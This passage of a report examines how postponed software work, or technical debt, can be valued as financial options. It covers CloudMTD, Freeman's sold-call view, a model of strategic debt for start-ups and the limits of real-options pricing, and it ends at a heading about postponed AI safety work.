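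It is more useful to consider the uncertainty about how often the team will extend the system. Version 3 takes about six hours more to produce than version 2 and saves about two more hours on each extension. If later extensions resembled the one in the study, version 3 would take less total time than version 2 from the third extension onward. A team that expects one extension but might need five has a reason to do the quicker refactorings now and wait to add the polymorphism until it knows how many extensions it will need.

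### CloudMTD

CloudMTD is the most detailed attempt to combine technical debt with options. Alzaghoul developed it in a doctoral thesis supervised by Bahsoon and in three papers written with him. It applies to systems built from web services that a company leases from outside suppliers. A travel agency, for example, might lease one service to search for flights and another to take payments. The company can't refactor a leased service because it can't see the code, but it can replace the service.

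CloudMTD treats the right to replace a service as a call option. A company may hold an option to grow, to switch, to abandon a service or to defer replacing it. Deferring makes sense when the company doesn't yet know how much traffic to expect or how reliable a new service will be, and waiting for that information is worth more than replacing the service immediately.

Alzaghoul values these options with a binomial tree, which extends the two-branch example over several periods. Each month the value of the new service either rises by a factor *u* or falls by a factor *d*. The analyst fills in the possible values from left to right until the option expires. At each end point the option is worth *V* − *C*, the value of the service minus the exercise price, or zero if that is negative. The analyst then works back towards the present, one month at a time:

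$$f = \frac{p f_u + (1-p) f_d}{1+r}$$

Here *f* is the option's value at one point in the tree, *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>d</sub>* are its values after a rise and a fall, *p* is the probability of a rise, and *r* is the interest rate for one period. If the holder may act before expiry, a full valuation also compares *f* at each point with the value of acting at once. Alzaghoul preferred the tree to the better-known Black–Scholes formula, which assumes a single decision date, because a company can reconsider a service every month.

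The model then compares the result with the rework cost, which covers acquiring and fitting the new service plus any interest that has built up:

$$\text{Technical debt} = \max(\text{rework cost} - \text{option value},\ 0)$$

Once the option is worth more than the rework, the debt is zero and counts as cleared. Debt in CloudMTD is the part of the cost that the expected benefits don't yet cover, so it can disappear because a forecast has improved, whereas the principal of an ordinary technical debt remains until somebody does the work.

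#### The travel agency case study

Alzaghoul used OptiViTA, a travel-agency system adapted from a University of Fribourg case study, to test the option to defer. The agency expects more traffic and is considering replacing one service with a higher-capacity one. It must decide whether to wait one month, when demand will still be low, or two months, when the high season begins.

The rework costs £200 and the exercise price is £40. Each month the value of the new service rises by 40% or falls by 10%, with even odds, and the interest rate is 5% a month. Alzaghoul assumed these inputs for the experiment and expected a real company's staff to supply their own. Alzaghoul states only that the starting value depends on the date, but the published results imply that it is £140 after a one-month wait and £196 after two months.

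With one month to run, the £140 service will be worth £196 or £126. After paying the £40, the company has £156 or £86, an average of £121, which is worth £115.24 today at 5%. By then the rework has cost £10 in interest and stands at £210, so the debt is £210 minus £115.24, or about £95. The same calculation with longer trees gives the other results, shown here to the nearest pound.

| Month | Option value, one-month wait | Debt, one-month wait | Option value, two-month wait | Debt, two-month wait |
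|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £115 | £95 | £177 | £43 |
| 2 | £132 | £88 | £199 | £31 |
| 3 | £149 | £81 | £223 | £17 |
| 4 | £169 | £71 | £249 | £1 |
| 5 | £189 | £61 | £278 | £0 |
| 6 | £212 | £48 | £308 | £0 |

The debt never clears if the agency waits one month, but it clears in the fifth month if the agency waits two. Alzaghoul concludes that the agency should wait for the high season, even though it will pay more interest.

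The conclusion is sensible, but it depends very little on option pricing. The two-month wait has a higher value because it starts from £196 instead of £140, which is one more 40% rise. The agency's forecast of the high season in effect determines the result before the tree is drawn. The right not to exercise the option adds no value, because even if the £140 service lost value six months in a row, it would still be worth £74, well above the £40 exercise price. The company would therefore exercise the option in every branch. An ordinary NPV calculation with the same inputs would give the same figures.

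The result depends on the probability *p*, which is set at 0.5. Financial analysts normally derive *p* from *u*, *d* and the interest rate, which here would give 0.3, and neither wait would then clear the debt within six months. The reported gain is also too high. Alzaghoul gives a surplus of about £78 in the fifth month by subtracting the original £200 cost of the rework from the option value. The debt calculation includes interest, which raises that cost to £260 and reduces the surplus to about £18.

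A cleared debt shows only that the benefits exceed the costs, not that the time has come to act. This is the NPV test again, and the widget factory passed it a year before the best time to invest. To find the best date, the company has to compare the surplus from different starting dates, all discounted to the same day.

The right to decline does affect the values in another of Alzaghoul's examples, about an invented social network that wants capacity for more users. It can choose between two new services, each worth £100 at the start. The first may rise by 50% or fall by 10% each month, has an exercise price of £100 and costs £130 in rework. Its option reaches about £150 in the sixth month and clears the debt. The second may rise by 50% or fall by 40%, with an exercise price of £80 and rework of £120. Its option reaches only about £57, and the debt remains. The second service does worse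 despite its wider spread because its larger possible fall reduces its average growth to 5% a month, compared with 20% for the first. A wider spread makes an option more valuable when the average outcome stays the same, as it did when the benefits of the rewrite widened to 240 and 0.

CloudMTD also estimates how much a replacement would disturb the rest of the system. Tracing the direct and indirect links between the travel agency's five services suggests that changing one would affect 60% of the system on average. Alzaghoul also grades the links by how hard they would be to rework. After one month, 53% are in the hardest grade, but after two months only 33% are, for instance because a supplier has upgraded an old service that would otherwise have needed special connecting code. Waiting can therefore make a replacement cheaper as well as better informed. However, the case study starts the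 rework cost at £200 for both dates, so its calculation in pounds doesn't reflect the easier links.

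## Does taking a shortcut buy an option or sell one?

Sullivan, Baldwin and Clark, and Alzaghoul valued rights that a software team holds, such as the right to swap one module for a better one. But every financial option also has a seller, who takes a payment now and may have to deliver something costly later. Chris Matts suggested that a team that writes messy code is in the seller's position. Steve Freeman, a programmer then working in financial institutions, wrote up the idea in 2010.

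### Messy code as a sold option

In *Bad code isn't Technical Debt, it's an unhedged Call Option*, Freeman (2010) gives the example of a supplier who takes a payment now and gives a shop the right to buy 10,000 chocolate Santas at 56 pence each until 10 December. If the market price stays low, the supplier keeps the payment and delivers nothing. If the price rises to 72 pence, the supplier has to buy the Santas at 72 pence and sell them at 56, losing £1,600 less the original payment. The supplier could hedge by keeping the Santas in stock or by arranging to buy them at 56 pence or less. Without a hedge, the supplier has sold what traders call an unhedged, or naked, call, and the possible loss is unlimited because the price could rise indefinitely.

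A programmer who adds a feature without tests or tidying saves time, much as the seller of an option collects a premium. If nobody ever touches that code again, cleaning it up would have wasted time. But something may force a change. A big new client may need the product on another platform, or a regulator may demand a new report. The whole team may leave, taking with it the unwritten knowledge that made the code intelligible. On this view, refactoring is like buying an option, which is how Bahsoon and Emmerich had also treated it.

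In an interview for InfoQ's *Is Unhedged Call Options a Better Metaphor for Bad Code?* (2014), Freeman described a code base as a portfolio of sold calls, one for each coding choice. Most changes exercise only a few of the calls and take little work, but a major change can take a great deal. Suppose 50 shortcuts each save a day, and each has a 2% chance this year of losing the team 20 days (these figures are illustrative, as are the other worked figures in this section unless a source is named). The expected loss is 20 days, well under the 50 saved. If the shortcuts cause trouble independently, the team will probably lose a few weeks at worst. If they would all cause trouble together, say in a move to a new platform, the expected loss is still 20 days, but there is a 2% chance of losing 1,000 days, most of a year's work for five programmers. Schmid's method of weighting each change by its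 probability gives the same answer in both cases.

Matts recommended asking the product owner for a long-term forecast of likely work, so that the team can see which messy parts of the code it will probably have to change. That helps with foreseeable changes, but Freeman worried most about changes nobody had forecast. He ended his post by wishing for a way to price flaws in code, and four years later he still knew of no tool that really analysed the trade-off. The sold-call argument is therefore a warning about how losses may arrive, without a formula for their size.

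### Expiry dates, accountants and insurance

Readers of the post raised two objections that still apply. One reader, who signed as Scott, pointed out that options expire, while unpaid debt "lives forever." The Santa supplier is out of danger on 11 December, but a team with messy code remains exposed until somebody repairs or retires it. The missing expiry date makes the team's position worse, because the longer a sold option lasts, the more chances it has to cost the seller money.

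The other objection, from a reader named Kevlin, was that an unhedged call might be a better model of bad code but was a worse metaphor. Most managers know little about options, whereas everyone is familiar with debt, and a metaphor that needs explaining doesn't help explain anything else. Someone replied in the same discussion that this depends on the audience. The accountants who control a software budget may see debt as an ordinary tool, and Freeman noted that tax breaks can even encourage a company to borrow more. Dickson, in *Why Your Manager LOVES Technical Debt and What to Do About It*, gave system administrators the same reason for talking about "naked call options" instead.

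Insurance may be a better comparison for both audiences. One reader quoted by InfoQ found that people didn't understand "options" but did understand "selling insurance", which, like selling an option, brings in a little money now at the risk of a large loss later. Cantor (2014) had already proposed pricing the risk this way in *Self-Insuring Your Software*. A company that ships software insures itself against any liability the software may later create, so it can ask what a policy covering that liability should cost. In *A Conversation With Murray Cantor (Part One)*, Betz records Cantor's rule that a company shouldn't ship code if the self-insurance costs more than the profit from the code.

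Suppose a company has code that will earn £50,000 but contains a flaw with a 2% chance of causing a £1 million loss. Insurance against that loss is worth £20,000, ignoring the insurer's overheads and profit, so the company can ship the code. If the chance is 6%, the insurance is worth £60,000 and the company should hold the code back. Even at 2%, the company would do better to fix the flaw first if the fix costs £5,000 and the delay costs little.

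Freeman's word "unlimited" is too strong for many shortcuts. The Santa supplier can't refuse to deliver, but a software team can often turn away the client who wants a new platform and lose only that client's business. A regulator is harder to refuse, but the company may still be able to withdraw the product.

### A shortcut as a bought option

*Strategic Technical Debt*, an August 2026 working paper by Rashid Azarang and Mohammad Reza Azarang Esfandiari, sets out the opposite model, which is based on the freedom to walk away. A team builds a first version of a product to find out whether anybody wants it. The team can build it carefully, or build it quickly and leave repairs for later. If the quick version fails, the team throws the code away and never makes the repairs. If it succeeds, the team repairs it and keeps the product. In the paper's terms, the team has bought a call option on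 a successful product, and the strike price is the cost of the repairs.

The quick version is the better choice if

$$C_r - C_s > \delta\,[\,pD + (1-p)\,\Delta\Pi\,]$$

The left side is what the team saves today, which is the cost of the careful (robust) version, *C<sub>r</sub>*, minus the cost of the quick one, *C<sub>s</sub>*. On the right, *p* is the probability that the product succeeds, and *D* is the cost of repairing the quick version if it does. If the product fails, the team may be able to reuse parts of its code in the next project. The lost salvage, ΔΠ, is the value of the careful version's reusable parts minus that of the quick version's. The factor *δ* discounts these later amounts to today. Provided the product is worth more than the repairs, its value drops out because both versions lead to the same product.

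Suppose the careful version costs 100 person-days, the quick one costs 40 and the repairs would take 90. The product has a 30% chance of success, and *δ* is 0.95. The quick version saves 60 days now. If the lost salvage is 20, the later cost is

$$0.95 \times (0.3 \times 90 + 0.7 \times 20) \approx 39,$$

and the shortcut wins by 21 days. If the lost salvage is 70, the later cost is

$$0.95 \times (0.3 \times 90 + 0.7 \times 70) \approx 72,$$

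and the shortcut loses by 12. The two versions break even when the lost salvage is about 52.

A calculation that leaves out salvage would favour the shortcut both times. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari use this to correct the common belief that a team should take on the most debt when it is most uncertain. With a lost salvage of 20, that belief is roughly right, and the shortcut is better whenever the chance of success is below about 62%. With a lost salvage of 70, the careful version is better at every chance of success, however low. The better choice depends on what the team would do after a failure. A team that would drop the line of work has little use for leftover code, but a team that would move on to a neighbouring idea might reuse its login and payment systems.

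Uncertainty about how much a successful product would be worth also favours the quick version. Suppose the product would be worth exactly 150 if people wanted it. After 90 days of repairs, a team with the quick version would gain 60. Now suppose it would be worth either 50 or 250, with even odds, and the team finds out which before it starts the repairs. The team abandons the product if it is worth 50 and gains 160 if it is worth 250, for an average gain of 80. A team with the careful version gets 150 on average either way, so only the quick version becomes more valuable. This holds for an investor who cares only about averages, but in a numerical check, Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari found that a founder who dislikes risk might prefer the careful version.

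### The price of a promise to repair

A team that postpones a repair commits to work it may never have to do. The shadow price of debt, *φ*, is the present value of a commitment to do one unit of repair work later. With a single experiment, *φ* is *δ* times *p*. In the worked example *φ* is 0.285, so a commitment to 90 days of repairs is equivalent to about 26 days of work today.

Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari then extend the model to a team that can run several experiments before its money runs out. After each one, the team revises its estimate of the chance of success. It can then give up, run another experiment or commit, which means paying to scale up the product and repair everything it has postponed. The shadow price, *φ*, is the chance that the team ever commits, discounted for the time until it does. In their illustrative calibration, *φ* is about 0.23 for a team that gives its product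 a 30% chance of success. For that team, a promise to do ten days of refactoring is equivalent to little more than two days of work now. In an established system that will almost certainly survive, *φ* is close to 1, so the same promise is equivalent to nearly ten days.

A team that commits to a product has to pay for the repairs in full, so a team with more debt needs stronger evidence that the product will succeed. Suppose a successful product would be worth 300 and scaling it up costs 100. Without debt, the team breaks even at a 33% chance of success. With 90 of repairs, it breaks even at 63%. The required chance is higher in the model because a team that commits also gives up the opportunity to run another experiment first. In the paper's calibration, it rises from 57% with no debt to 88% at the highest level of debt. A heavily indebted team could therefore be right to run another experiment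 before scaling up a product, even if it thinks the product has an 80% chance of success.

The shadow price also determines when to repair. If the debt causes no interest, the team should wait until it commits, since paying earlier means paying in full for something it may never owe. If the debt does cause interest, the team should repair early when

$$\rho \times N > 1 - \varphi,$$

where *ρ* is the interest per period as a share of the principal and *N* is the expected number of periods, discounted, for which the team would otherwise hold the debt. The online shop's refactoring had a principal of 20 days and interest of two days a month, so *ρ* is 10%. Suppose *N* is four months, which makes the left side 0.4. A new shop with a shadow price of 0.23 should wait, because 0.4 is less than 0.77. An established shop with a shadow price of 0.9 should refactor now, because 0.4 is more than 0.1.

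### What start-ups have done

*Strategic Technical Debt* contains no empirical results, though Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari describe studies that could test its model. Their main prediction is that teams make few repairs while they are experimenting, then a burst of them once a product has proved successful.

Earlier interviews lend this some support. Besker, Martini and colleagues (2018), in *Embracing Technical Debt, from a Startup Company Perspective*, interviewed 16 people at seven start-ups in Sweden and New Zealand. All seven companies had built up significant debt before their first sale, and most began to reduce it once they had a customer. One interviewee thought it would be "silly" to build something debt-free before proving it was worth paying for. Another company had spent 10% of what a debt-free version would have cost. Two of the seven did a major refactoring or complete redesign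 before they had any customers, but they were fixing problems they had not created on purpose, and the model covers only deliberate shortcuts.

The interviews also suggest a different reason for the timing. Teams cleaned up their code before hiring, so that new developers could understand it and wouldn't copy bad practices from it. Successful start-ups hire people, so a burst of repairs after success might have nothing to do with the value of waiting. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari recognise this problem and propose comparing start-ups that prove their product before raising money with start-ups that raise money before they have any evidence of use. Their model predicts a burst of repairs in the first group and none in the second.

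They also assume that walking away from a failed product costs nothing. *Exploration of Technical Debt in Start-ups* (Klotins, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues, 2023) reports that many founders believe failure writes off the debt, but its survey of 86 start-ups gives reason for caution. Companies that were still active reported less debt than those that had closed or been acquired. Debt may have made it harder for the closed companies to change direction, or a takeover may just reveal debt that the original team had learned to work around. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it measured opinions at one point in time and 63 of the 86 companies were still active.

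If debt makes failure more likely, the rule overstates the value of shortcuts, because it uses the same *p* for both versions. In the earlier case where lost salvage is 20, the shortcut wins by 21 days. But suppose a successful product is worth 400, the quick version leaves nothing to salvage, and its messy code slows the team enough to cut the chance of success from 30% to 20%. The shortcut then loses by about 8 days.

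### Four kinds of debt and a test question

The option model applies only to some shortcuts. To tell which, Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari ask whether any of the cost would still have been paid if the project ended tomorrow.

A debt is strategic if its cost falls due only when the project succeeds and continues. It is toxic if it imposes an expected loss for as long as the team holds it, whether or not the project succeeds. Either type can also be epistemic or contagious. Epistemic debt spoils the evidence that a later decision depends on. Contagious debt is a shortcut that other parts of the program come to rely on, so the repair grows with the program.

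| Shortcut | When the cost arises | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Settings written directly into the code | When the product needs to scale up | Strategic |
| Passwords written directly into the code | Whenever a thief finds them | Toxic |
| No backups of irreplaceable data | Whenever the data is lost | Toxic |
| No record of how people use a trial version | When the team tries to learn from the trial | Epistemic |
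| A quick fix in an interface that other parts use | When the team replaces it, at a price that rises with each new user | Contagious |

The question has to be about expected cost. A security hole that nobody has exploited is still toxic, even if the project ends tomorrow without any loss, because an attack could have come at any time. If the question is taken literally, ordinary interest also counts as toxic. The online shop loses two days a month to its tangled payment code whether or not the shop survives, and few people would call that toxic. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari treat such slowdowns separately, as a carrying cost, but their definition counts any debt with a "material unconditional component" as toxic and doesn't say how much is material.

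The chance that a project will fail does not discount its toxic debt, because the expected losses begin immediately. A security hole with a 1% chance each month of causing a loss worth 200 days has an expected loss of two days a month. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari prove that a toxic shortcut is never better than the same shortcut without the hazard, assuming that the safe version takes no more effort to build. A toxic shortcut can still beat a careful build, although an earlier draft claimed otherwise. With a 15% chance of harm per period and up to six experiments, it did so in 7% to 18% of the situations they modelled. If removing a hazard takes extra effort, a team needs to weigh that effort against the expected loss.

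Coding agents make the distinction more important. They make it cheaper to protect a database, so a team saves less by skipping the work, but a theft does as much damage as before. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari expect that as code gets cheaper, the hard part will be working out which shortcuts are toxic.

Epistemic debt can make an experiment worthless even if the team never has to repair anything. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being good, and the team wants to be 60% sure before scaling up. In a well-measured trial, 90% of good products pass and 10% of bad ones do. Of 100 such products, 27 good ones and 7 bad ones would pass, so a product that passes has a 79% chance of being good. If poor measurement changes the pass rates to 60% and 40%, 18 good products and 28 bad ones pass, and the chance is only 39%. The team would not scale up after either result, so the trial cannot change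 its decision. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) uses a similar name for the gap between what a program does and what its maintainers can explain, which is closer to Freeman's case of the team that leaves and takes its knowledge with it.

Contagious debt was known before the 2026 model. *The Danger of Architectural Technical Debt* (2015) described it at five large companies. Martini and Bosch (2017) studied nine sites at six companies for *On the interest of architectural technical debt* and found that contagion could make interest compound. Contagion can also reverse the advice to wait. Suppose a repair takes 10 days now but will take 100 by the time the team might commit, because new code keeps building on the shortcut. At a shadow price of 0.23, promising to do the repair later is equivalent to 23 days of work now, which is more than 10, so the team should repair now. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari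 discuss contagion only informally, and in their equations each shortcut adds a fixed amount of debt.

### How far the test reconciles the two views

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing the same shortcut with different alternatives. In the worked example, the quick version takes 40 days and gives the team a chance at a product, which looks like buying an option if the alternative is building nothing. Compared with the careful version, it saves 60 days now but leaves the team with a 30% chance of owing 90 days of work later, which looks much more like selling an option.

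The difference is whether anything limits the cost. A team with strategic debt never has to pay more than the product is worth, because it can abandon the product instead. Before launch, it also shouldn't have to pay more than the cost of rebuilding the program from what it has learned. The Santa supplier has no such protection, and neither does a company with a security hole, because closing the product won't bring back stolen data. The test question separates these cases fairly well, and it also divides Freeman's examples. A big client who wants a new platform usually turns up because the product is doing well, and the team can decline, whereas a failure just before a deadline can happen to any product.

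The test doesn't address Freeman's complaint that the cost is unpredictable, because the debt rule assumes *D* is known and a strategic debt can turn out far larger than the team expected. The limit set by rebuilding also weakens after launch, when a new version must take over customers' data and reproduce undocumented behaviour that people rely on. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari acknowledge that this is awkward for their model, which puts most of the repair work at that point.

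A shortcut can also change from one kind to another without anyone deciding to change it. A prototype that stores test data without a password is harmless until the first customer enters real names and addresses. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari therefore advise teams to ask again which kind of shortcut they have when something external first depends on it, or after a number of releases chosen in advance.

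## When can an option price be trusted?

A team that treats postponed work as an option it has bought or sold must price that option to compare it with other uses of its time. In finance, option prices are unusually trustworthy because anyone who trades at a wrong price gives someone else a riskless profit. Software teams can use the same formulas, but their work seldom meets the conditions that make the formulas reliable.

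### Copying an option

The share in the earlier example trades at £100 and will end the year at £130 or £70. (Worked figures in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.) The right to buy it for £100 will pay £30 or nothing. A trader without that right could borrow £35 free of interest, add £15 and buy half a share. If the share rises, the half-share will be worth £65, which leaves £30 after the trader repays the loan. If it falls, the half-share will be worth £35, just enough to repay the loan.

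The half-share and the loan together copy the option's payoff exactly. They cost the trader £15, so the option must cost £15 too. If a buyer offered £20, the trader could sell the option, put together the copy for £15 and keep £5 however the share price moved. Economists call this riskless profit arbitrage and the copy a replicating portfolio.

This price does not depend on the probability of a rise. An optimist who puts that probability at 80% expects the option to pay £24 on average, but has no reason to pay more than the £15 the copy costs. The price does depend on volatility. If the share could end only at £110 or £90, the copy would cost £5.

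The Black–Scholes formula applies the same reasoning to a price that moves continuously, with the trader constantly adjusting the copy. Traders can estimate volatility from past prices or infer it from the prices of traded options. In *The Limitations of No-Arbitrage Arguments for Real Options*, Hubalek and Schachermayer (1999) attribute much of the formula's success to prices that don't depend on anyone's preferences.

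They then considered an option on something that nobody trades, such as one brand of crude oil, when traders can buy a very similar brand. They proved that unless the two prices move in perfect step, the rule against arbitrage allows any option price above zero, even when the brands are very similar. Traders can't tell from the price of one brand how fast the other will rise on average, so they can justify very high or very low option prices depending on how fast they expect it to rise. In practice nobody would pay ten times the price of the oil for the right to buy it, but only people's own beliefs and attitudes to risk rule that out.

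Hedging with a substitute asset can still reduce risk. In a simplified case, Hubalek and Schachermayer showed that the best hedge leaves a fraction 1 − *ρ*<sup>2</sup> of the variance, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two assets. At a correlation of 0.9, 19% of the variance remains, so the typical error is about 44% of what it would be without a hedge.

### What software work lacks

Nobody trades the savings from tidier payment code, and no listed share rises and falls with them. *Towards a Well-Founded Valuation of Managerial Flexibilities in IT Investment Projects* (Heinrich, Müller and colleagues, 2015) compares four assumptions behind Black–Scholes with what happens in IT projects.

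| Assumption | What happens in IT projects | Likely effect on the calculated option value |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits vary like a share price, with no upper limit | Cost savings have a ceiling, and software goes out of date | Too high |
| The cost is fixed and known | Requirements and labour costs change | Usually too low |
| Investors can trade the project or a perfect substitute | Most of the risks are peculiar to the project | Too high for a company that dislikes risk |
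| The option lasts for a known time | Staffing and other problems change the schedule | Too high for a company that dislikes risk |

Some errors make the value too high and others make it too low, so a team can't correct for them by lowering every value. Heinrich and colleagues found 42 articles whose methods changed at least one of the assumptions. No method met more than two of the looser assumptions that IT projects need, and none handled an uncertain duration.

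Volatility is also a problem because a software team has no price record to measure it from. *Valuing Real Options* (2002) criticises the volatility estimate in a valuation of the retailer Home Depot's option to expand, calling it arbitrary and decisive for the result. The monthly rises and falls in CloudMTD were likewise Alzaghoul's own assumptions.

### Five prices for one gas field

Specialists disagree about what to do when there is no traded copy. In *Real Options Analysis*, Borison (2003) applied five approaches to the same invented case. A company can buy and develop a gas field now for $175 million, or pay $20 million for the right to do so in two years at the same price. It doesn't know how much gas is in the ground or what the gas will sell for.

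In the classic approach, the analyst looks for a traded twin. Borison chose Newfield, a gas producer with twelve times the field's reserves, and valued the field at a twelfth of Newfield's market value. In the subjective approach, the analyst uses the same formula but estimates the inputs without looking for a twin. Borison considered this inconsistent, because the analyst should use the twin's price if a twin exists, and the formula is unjustified if none does.

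Tom Copeland and Vladimir Antikarov's "marketed asset disclaimer" approach doesn't need a twin, because it treats the project's own NPV as the price it would fetch on a market. Under the revised classic approach, the analyst uses option pricing for projects whose main risks have a market price, and a decision tree with estimated probabilities for all others. The integrated approach, which James Smith and Robert Nau pioneered, makes the same split among the risks within a project instead of among whole projects. In Borison's case, the analyst values the price risk using the gas market and the quantity risk using estimates from the company's geologists.

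| Approach | Main inputs | Value of the field | Value of the option | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Newfield's share price | $157 million | $19 million | Buy neither |
| Subjective | General industry experience | $225 million | $71 million | Buy the option |
| Marketed asset disclaimer | Company forecasts, discounted at 13% | $322 million | $113 million | Buy the field |
| Revised classic | The same forecasts, discounted at the risk-free rate | $474 million | $300 million | Buy the field |
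| Integrated | Market data for the gas price, company estimates for the quantity | $225 million | $125 million | Buy the option |

These values do not subtract the $175 million or $20 million that the company would pay. The classic and subjective approaches use the same formula, so the gap between $19 million and $71 million comes from the inputs. Raising the volatility from 25% to 30% explains about $4 million of it, and the rest comes from the higher estimate of what the field is worth. The discount rate explains most of the large gap between the marketed asset disclaimer and the revised classic approach.

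Borison judged the classic, subjective and marketed-asset approaches unfit for practical use. He accepted the revised classic approach for rough answers and preferred the integrated approach when accuracy mattered. In *Real Options* (2005), Copeland and Antikarov nevertheless proposed a four-step method that begins with the project's own NPV.

Arnold and Shockley, in *Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance*, argue that real-options analysis is justified whenever investors want managers to maximise NPV. If a company already trusts NPV without a traded twin, it seems odd to demand one for an option. But Borison points out that the two methods use different kinds of twin. To set the discount rate for an NPV, an analyst needs a traded asset with similar exposure to the market as a whole, whereas a trader copying an option needs an asset that gives the same return as the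 project in every outcome. Even if Arnold and Shockley are right, the option price can be no more reliable than the NPV it is based on.

Most of the uncertainty about a refactoring concerns one company's plans and one program's code, which suggests using a decision tree. The integrated approach also reduces to a decision tree when none of the risks has a market price.

### A market price or an estimate?

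Working backwards through such a tree, with estimated probabilities and a chosen discount rate, is a form of dynamic programming. The earlier comparison between rewriting the single-currency module now and rewriting it in a year was a small example. Borison reports that Dixit and Pindyck recommend dynamic programming where traded assets can't match a project's risk, and that they name research and development as a possible case.

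The method needs no traded copy, but the probabilities now affect the answer. Waiting was worth 45.5 person-days at even odds that the company would sell abroad, but it is worth 27.3 if the chance is 30% and 63.6 if it is 70%. The best timing also depends on the chance. If the old module causes interest (extra work) with a present value of 35 person-days over the year, a team that puts the chance at 30% should wait, while one that puts it at 70% should rewrite the module now. Two people who disagreed in the same way about the £100 share would still have to accept the same £15 price.

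The discount rate is also a matter of judgement. In *Getting real with Real Options*, Grasselli (2018) argues that a single rate can hardly express a company's attitude to risk, and models that attitude directly. In his example, a company that can hedge fully and has no deadline invests once the benefits reach twice the cost. If it has ten years to decide and can't hedge at all, it invests sooner but still waits for benefits above the cost. The more it dislikes risk, the closer its decision comes to the plain NPV rule. Waiting can therefore be valuable even when no traded asset replicates the project, but nobody can observe that value in market prices.

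### Can anyone say when to stop?

Even with good estimates, an option price can't be trusted if the team ignores what it learns. Adner and Levinthal's *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) argues that investing in stages doesn't by itself create an option. The flexibility comes from being able to abandon the project after bad news.

The plan to start with a trial page for foreign customers was worth 35.9 person-days before interest, assuming the team would drop the rewrite if the trial failed. If the team still finishes the rewrite after half of failed trials, the plan is worth 22.5 person-days. If it always finishes the rewrite, the plan is worth 9.1, the same as doing the whole rewrite at once.

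Adner and Levinthal explain why stopping a project is hard. The holder of a share option watches a price that other people set, whereas a company can keep working on a project to improve the result. After a failed trial, the team can still try another country or a different design, so the failure doesn't prove that the idea can never work. The team may also discover possibilities nobody had in mind at the start. Most projects have no expiry date to force a decision, and their managers may suffer if the projects close. Managers at one high-technology firm spoke of a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving.

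A company can deal with this by fixing the target market, technical approach and deadline in advance, but it may then throw away useful discoveries. Adner and Levinthal therefore thought that real options suited overseas factories and licences better than open-ended product development.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, replied that this was too narrow. Researchers used "real option" to mean at least four things, including a particular project, a choice about a project, a general way of thinking about strategy, and the part of a company's value that comes from growth opportunities. Companies can also expand, shrink, delay or redirect a project, and rigid criteria for stopping it leave no room for learning. In their view, a project that runs too long is a failure of management and doesn't discredit the theory.

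In one reported case, a team had planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places. After discussions with McGrath, the team planned instead to start in small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it stood. The company later closed the separate venture and added the project to an existing business. Redirecting the project was easier because the company had committed less money.

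In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied that treating the difficulty as an implementation problem ignores what companies give up to make stopping efficient. They also distinguished experiments that uncover new possibilities from investments that give access to a known set of next steps.

Adner and Levinthal have the stronger case on the narrower question of pricing. The Bluetooth project suggests that option reasoning can improve a plan even when nobody can list all the outcomes, but an analyst can't calculate a value without such a list. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on the best way to apply the theory. They also cite a study by Reuer and Leiblein in which expanding abroad did not limit companies' losses, although options theory had suggested it might.

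Sometimes it makes sense to continue a project after bad news. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, calls attention to "rational escalation" in the presence of sunk costs. Suppose a team has spent 60 days on a 100-day rewrite and learns that the result will be worth only 50 days of work. It should finish, because only 40 days remain, although it would not have started had it known. Finishing loses 50 days in all and stopping would lose 60, so the right to stop is worth nothing at that point.

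### Amram's objection and the missing test

Martha Amram helped popularise real options, and her 1999 book with Nalin Kulatilaka is Borison's main example of the classic approach. But in *Why Real Options Is the Wrong Approach to Software Valuation*, Amram (2004) rejected attempts in several academic papers to apply the method to software design.

Amram and Kulatilaka had already narrowed their claims for the method in a 2000 article. As *Reality Check for Real Options* reports, they held that other frameworks work better when an option's value and use can't be tied to risks with a market price. Borison says they gave drug research as an example of a project with mainly private risks. A refactoring's risks are also mainly private, so their argument is a good reason not to price one with Black–Scholes. The argument doesn't apply to dynamic programming, which doesn't depend on market prices.

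We could still trust a method with doubtful assumptions if it predicted well. To test this, researchers could value a batch of postponed repairs, wait a few years, and compare the values with what the repairs actually cost and saved. Published tests of this kind are hard to find for software. Mavridis and colleagues measured programmers' hours in their refactoring experiment but assumed the revenue.

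Research on other industries mostly doesn't test whether option prices are accurate. McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, found that drug companies' investments were consistent with options reasoning, but this doesn't show whether any valuation was accurate. *Real Options Logic Revisited* is more relevant because it examines sales of new products. Companies that invested in stages had higher sales, but small initial commitments and moving resources between projects had no direct effect on their own. Because companies can invest in stages without using an option formula, the result only weakly supports option pricing.

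Real-options valuation has not become routine either. Triantis and Borison (2001), in *Real Options*, interviewed 39 people from 34 companies and concluded that it had a "solid, albeit limited, foothold". In 2015, Heinrich and colleagues wrote that companies rarely used it for IT projects because managers found the projects far more complex than financial options.

### Conditions for a useful price

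Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, summarises Adner and Levinthal's requirements as a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision later. A price needs more than that. Only a traded copy can give a market price, but an estimate from dynamic programming can still be useful, whether for a refactoring or a safety evaluation, if it meets six conditions:

- The team can define the asset, meaning the benefit that the postponed work would bring, and say how to measure it.
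- The team knows the strike, or can put it within a range too narrow to change the decision.
- There is a date or an event at which somebody must decide.
- Waiting has a bounded downside, including for people outside the team.
- The team has a real right to stop, and somebody with the authority to use it would do so after bad news.
- The team can estimate the probabilities, benefits and discount rate from evidence, and reasonable changes to them don't reverse the decision.

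## What safety work have AI developers postponed?

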